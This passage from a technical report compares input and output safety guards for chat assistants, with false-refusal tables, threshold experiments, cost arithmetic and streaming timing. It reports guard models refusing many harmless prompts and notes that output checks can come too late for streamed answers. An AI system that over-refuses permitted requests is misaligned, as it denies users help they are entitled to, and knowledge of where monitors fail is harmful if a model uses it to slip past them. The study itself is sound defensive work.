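Li and Zhan argue that guards refuse too often because they judge the request without considering the answer. A harmful request may lead to a refusal, a warning or harmful help, and an input check has to treat all three alike. A question that only sounds dangerous will usually get a harmless answer, which a check on the answer can detect. Li and Zhan's guard, OutGuard, uses the model's internal activity to predict whether the answer will be harmful.

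OutGuard is weak evidence for the argument because it refused 58% of the safe prompts in XSTest with one model and 63% with another when the prompts were paired with machine-generated images. The other guards did worse, refusing between 71% and 100%.

The figures in *PGuard* are a more direct test of the idea, because the same guard models judged both harmless requests and harmless answers. The table shows the share of each that four of these models flagged.

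| Guard | XSTest requests | XSTest answers | WildChat requests | WildChat answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.0% | 3.9% |
| WildGuard-7B | 1.1% | 0.4% | 5.5% | 1.4% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 7.7% | 0.7% | 10.3% | 4.2% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 3.8% | 21.8% | 15.0% | 10.4% |

The guards flagged far fewer answers than requests, except for PolyGuard on XSTest. Qwen3Guard's rates are high partly because the researchers counted its "controversial" verdicts as unsafe.

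Adding an answer check to an input check can only block more, so an answer check lowers false refusals only if it replaces some of the blocking at the input. Cognetti and Krishnamachari tried a compromise with Jev, which had raised false refusals from 1.2% to 10.8% as a plain input check. They had Jev block a request outright only if its harm score was at least .9 and let it through if the score was below .3. For scores in between, Jev checked the model's answer before blocking or allowing it.

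False refusals fell to 4.0%, and the share of harmful prompts answered rose from 2.4% to 5.6%. "What is suicide?", a harmless question that the plain input check had blocked, now got through. The drop in false refusals came from the higher threshold for blocking requests. With the answer check switched off, false refusals would have been only 1.6%. The answer check blocked 13 answers, seven to harmful prompts and six to harmless ones, including a question about staging a massacre for a television show.

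A plain input check with its threshold raised to .765 did slightly better than this version, answering 4.6% of harmful prompts with the same false refusal rate of 4.0%. Tuning all three thresholds lowered the share of harmful prompts answered to 3.9%. That advantage disappeared when Cognetti and Krishnamachari chose the thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest, and the best setting they found then used no answer check. One small test cannot rule out a benefit, but developers should try adjusting the input check's threshold before adding a second check.

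### Whether early blocking saves computation

The usual reply in favour of input checks is that they stop a harmful request before the system spends anything on an answer. How much this saves depends on how many requests are harmful. Suppose an answer takes 600 tokens and a check takes 200, whether it reads the request or the answer. For 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, the totals are:

no check: 1,000 × 600 = 600,000 tokens

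check on the answer: 1,000 × 600 + 1,000 × 200 = 800,000 tokens

check on the request: 1,000 × 200 + 990 × 600 = 794,000 tokens

Checking the request is less than 1% cheaper than checking the answer, and each costs about a third more than no check. The real saving would be even smaller, because the model would refuse most of the ten harmful requests in a few words. Early blocking saves a lot only when harmful requests make up a large share of traffic, such as during an attack.

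Timing is a better reason to check the request first. Many assistants show an answer as the model writes it, so a check at the end comes too late to keep harmful text from the user. The developer can hold back the answer until it is complete and checked, which makes everyone wait, or check it while the model is writing. The guard in *PGuard* checks during writing by reading the chat model's internal activity. Of the unsafe answers it detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text. At that point the internal activity still contains a lot of information about the request, so some of these early flags may be judgements of the request rather than the answer.

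Such a guard also costs little to run. In Alibaba's measurements, it added 3.6% to the cost of serving text, while a second large guard model raised the total to as much as 2.7 times the original. The chat model in that comparison was apparently about as small as the guards, so the same guard would add proportionally less to a much larger model. However, such a guard is tied to one model, as *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) points out, so the bank could use it only if it ran the chat model itself.

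A developer can also start the input check and the answer at the same time. NVIDIA's *Speculative Generation* describes this as an experimental option in NeMo Guardrails, for answers that the user receives all at once. The check then adds little or no delay for harmless requests, and the system discards the answers to unsafe requests, which make up 2% of the total in NVIDIA's example. NVIDIA's *Parallel Execution of Input and Output Rails* describes how developers can save time by running several checks in parallel.

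OpenAI's software for building agents runs input checks alongside the model by default. OpenAI warns that the model may already have used tokens or tools by the time a check fails, and recommends running the check first when starting the main agent would be too costly or risky. For the bank's chat assistant, with one harmful request in a hundred, running both at once would waste very little. If the assistant could also move money, the check would have to finish before the model started.
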